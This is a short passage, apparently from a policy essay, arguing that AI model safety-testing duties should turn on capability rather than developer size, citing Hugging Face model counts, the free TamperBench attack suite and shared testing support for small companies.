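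A better dividing line is what the model can do. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. Most small models could skip the expensive tests after a quick check showed they lacked the dangerous capability. TamperBench is free and runs a set of attacks from a single script, so a small developer could look for obvious weaknesses before paying anyone.

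A small company with a highly capable model would still need help with testing, perhaps from a public laboratory or a shared fund. If it could not get the tests done, it could publish the model without claiming that it resists misuse, unless some other rule required approval.
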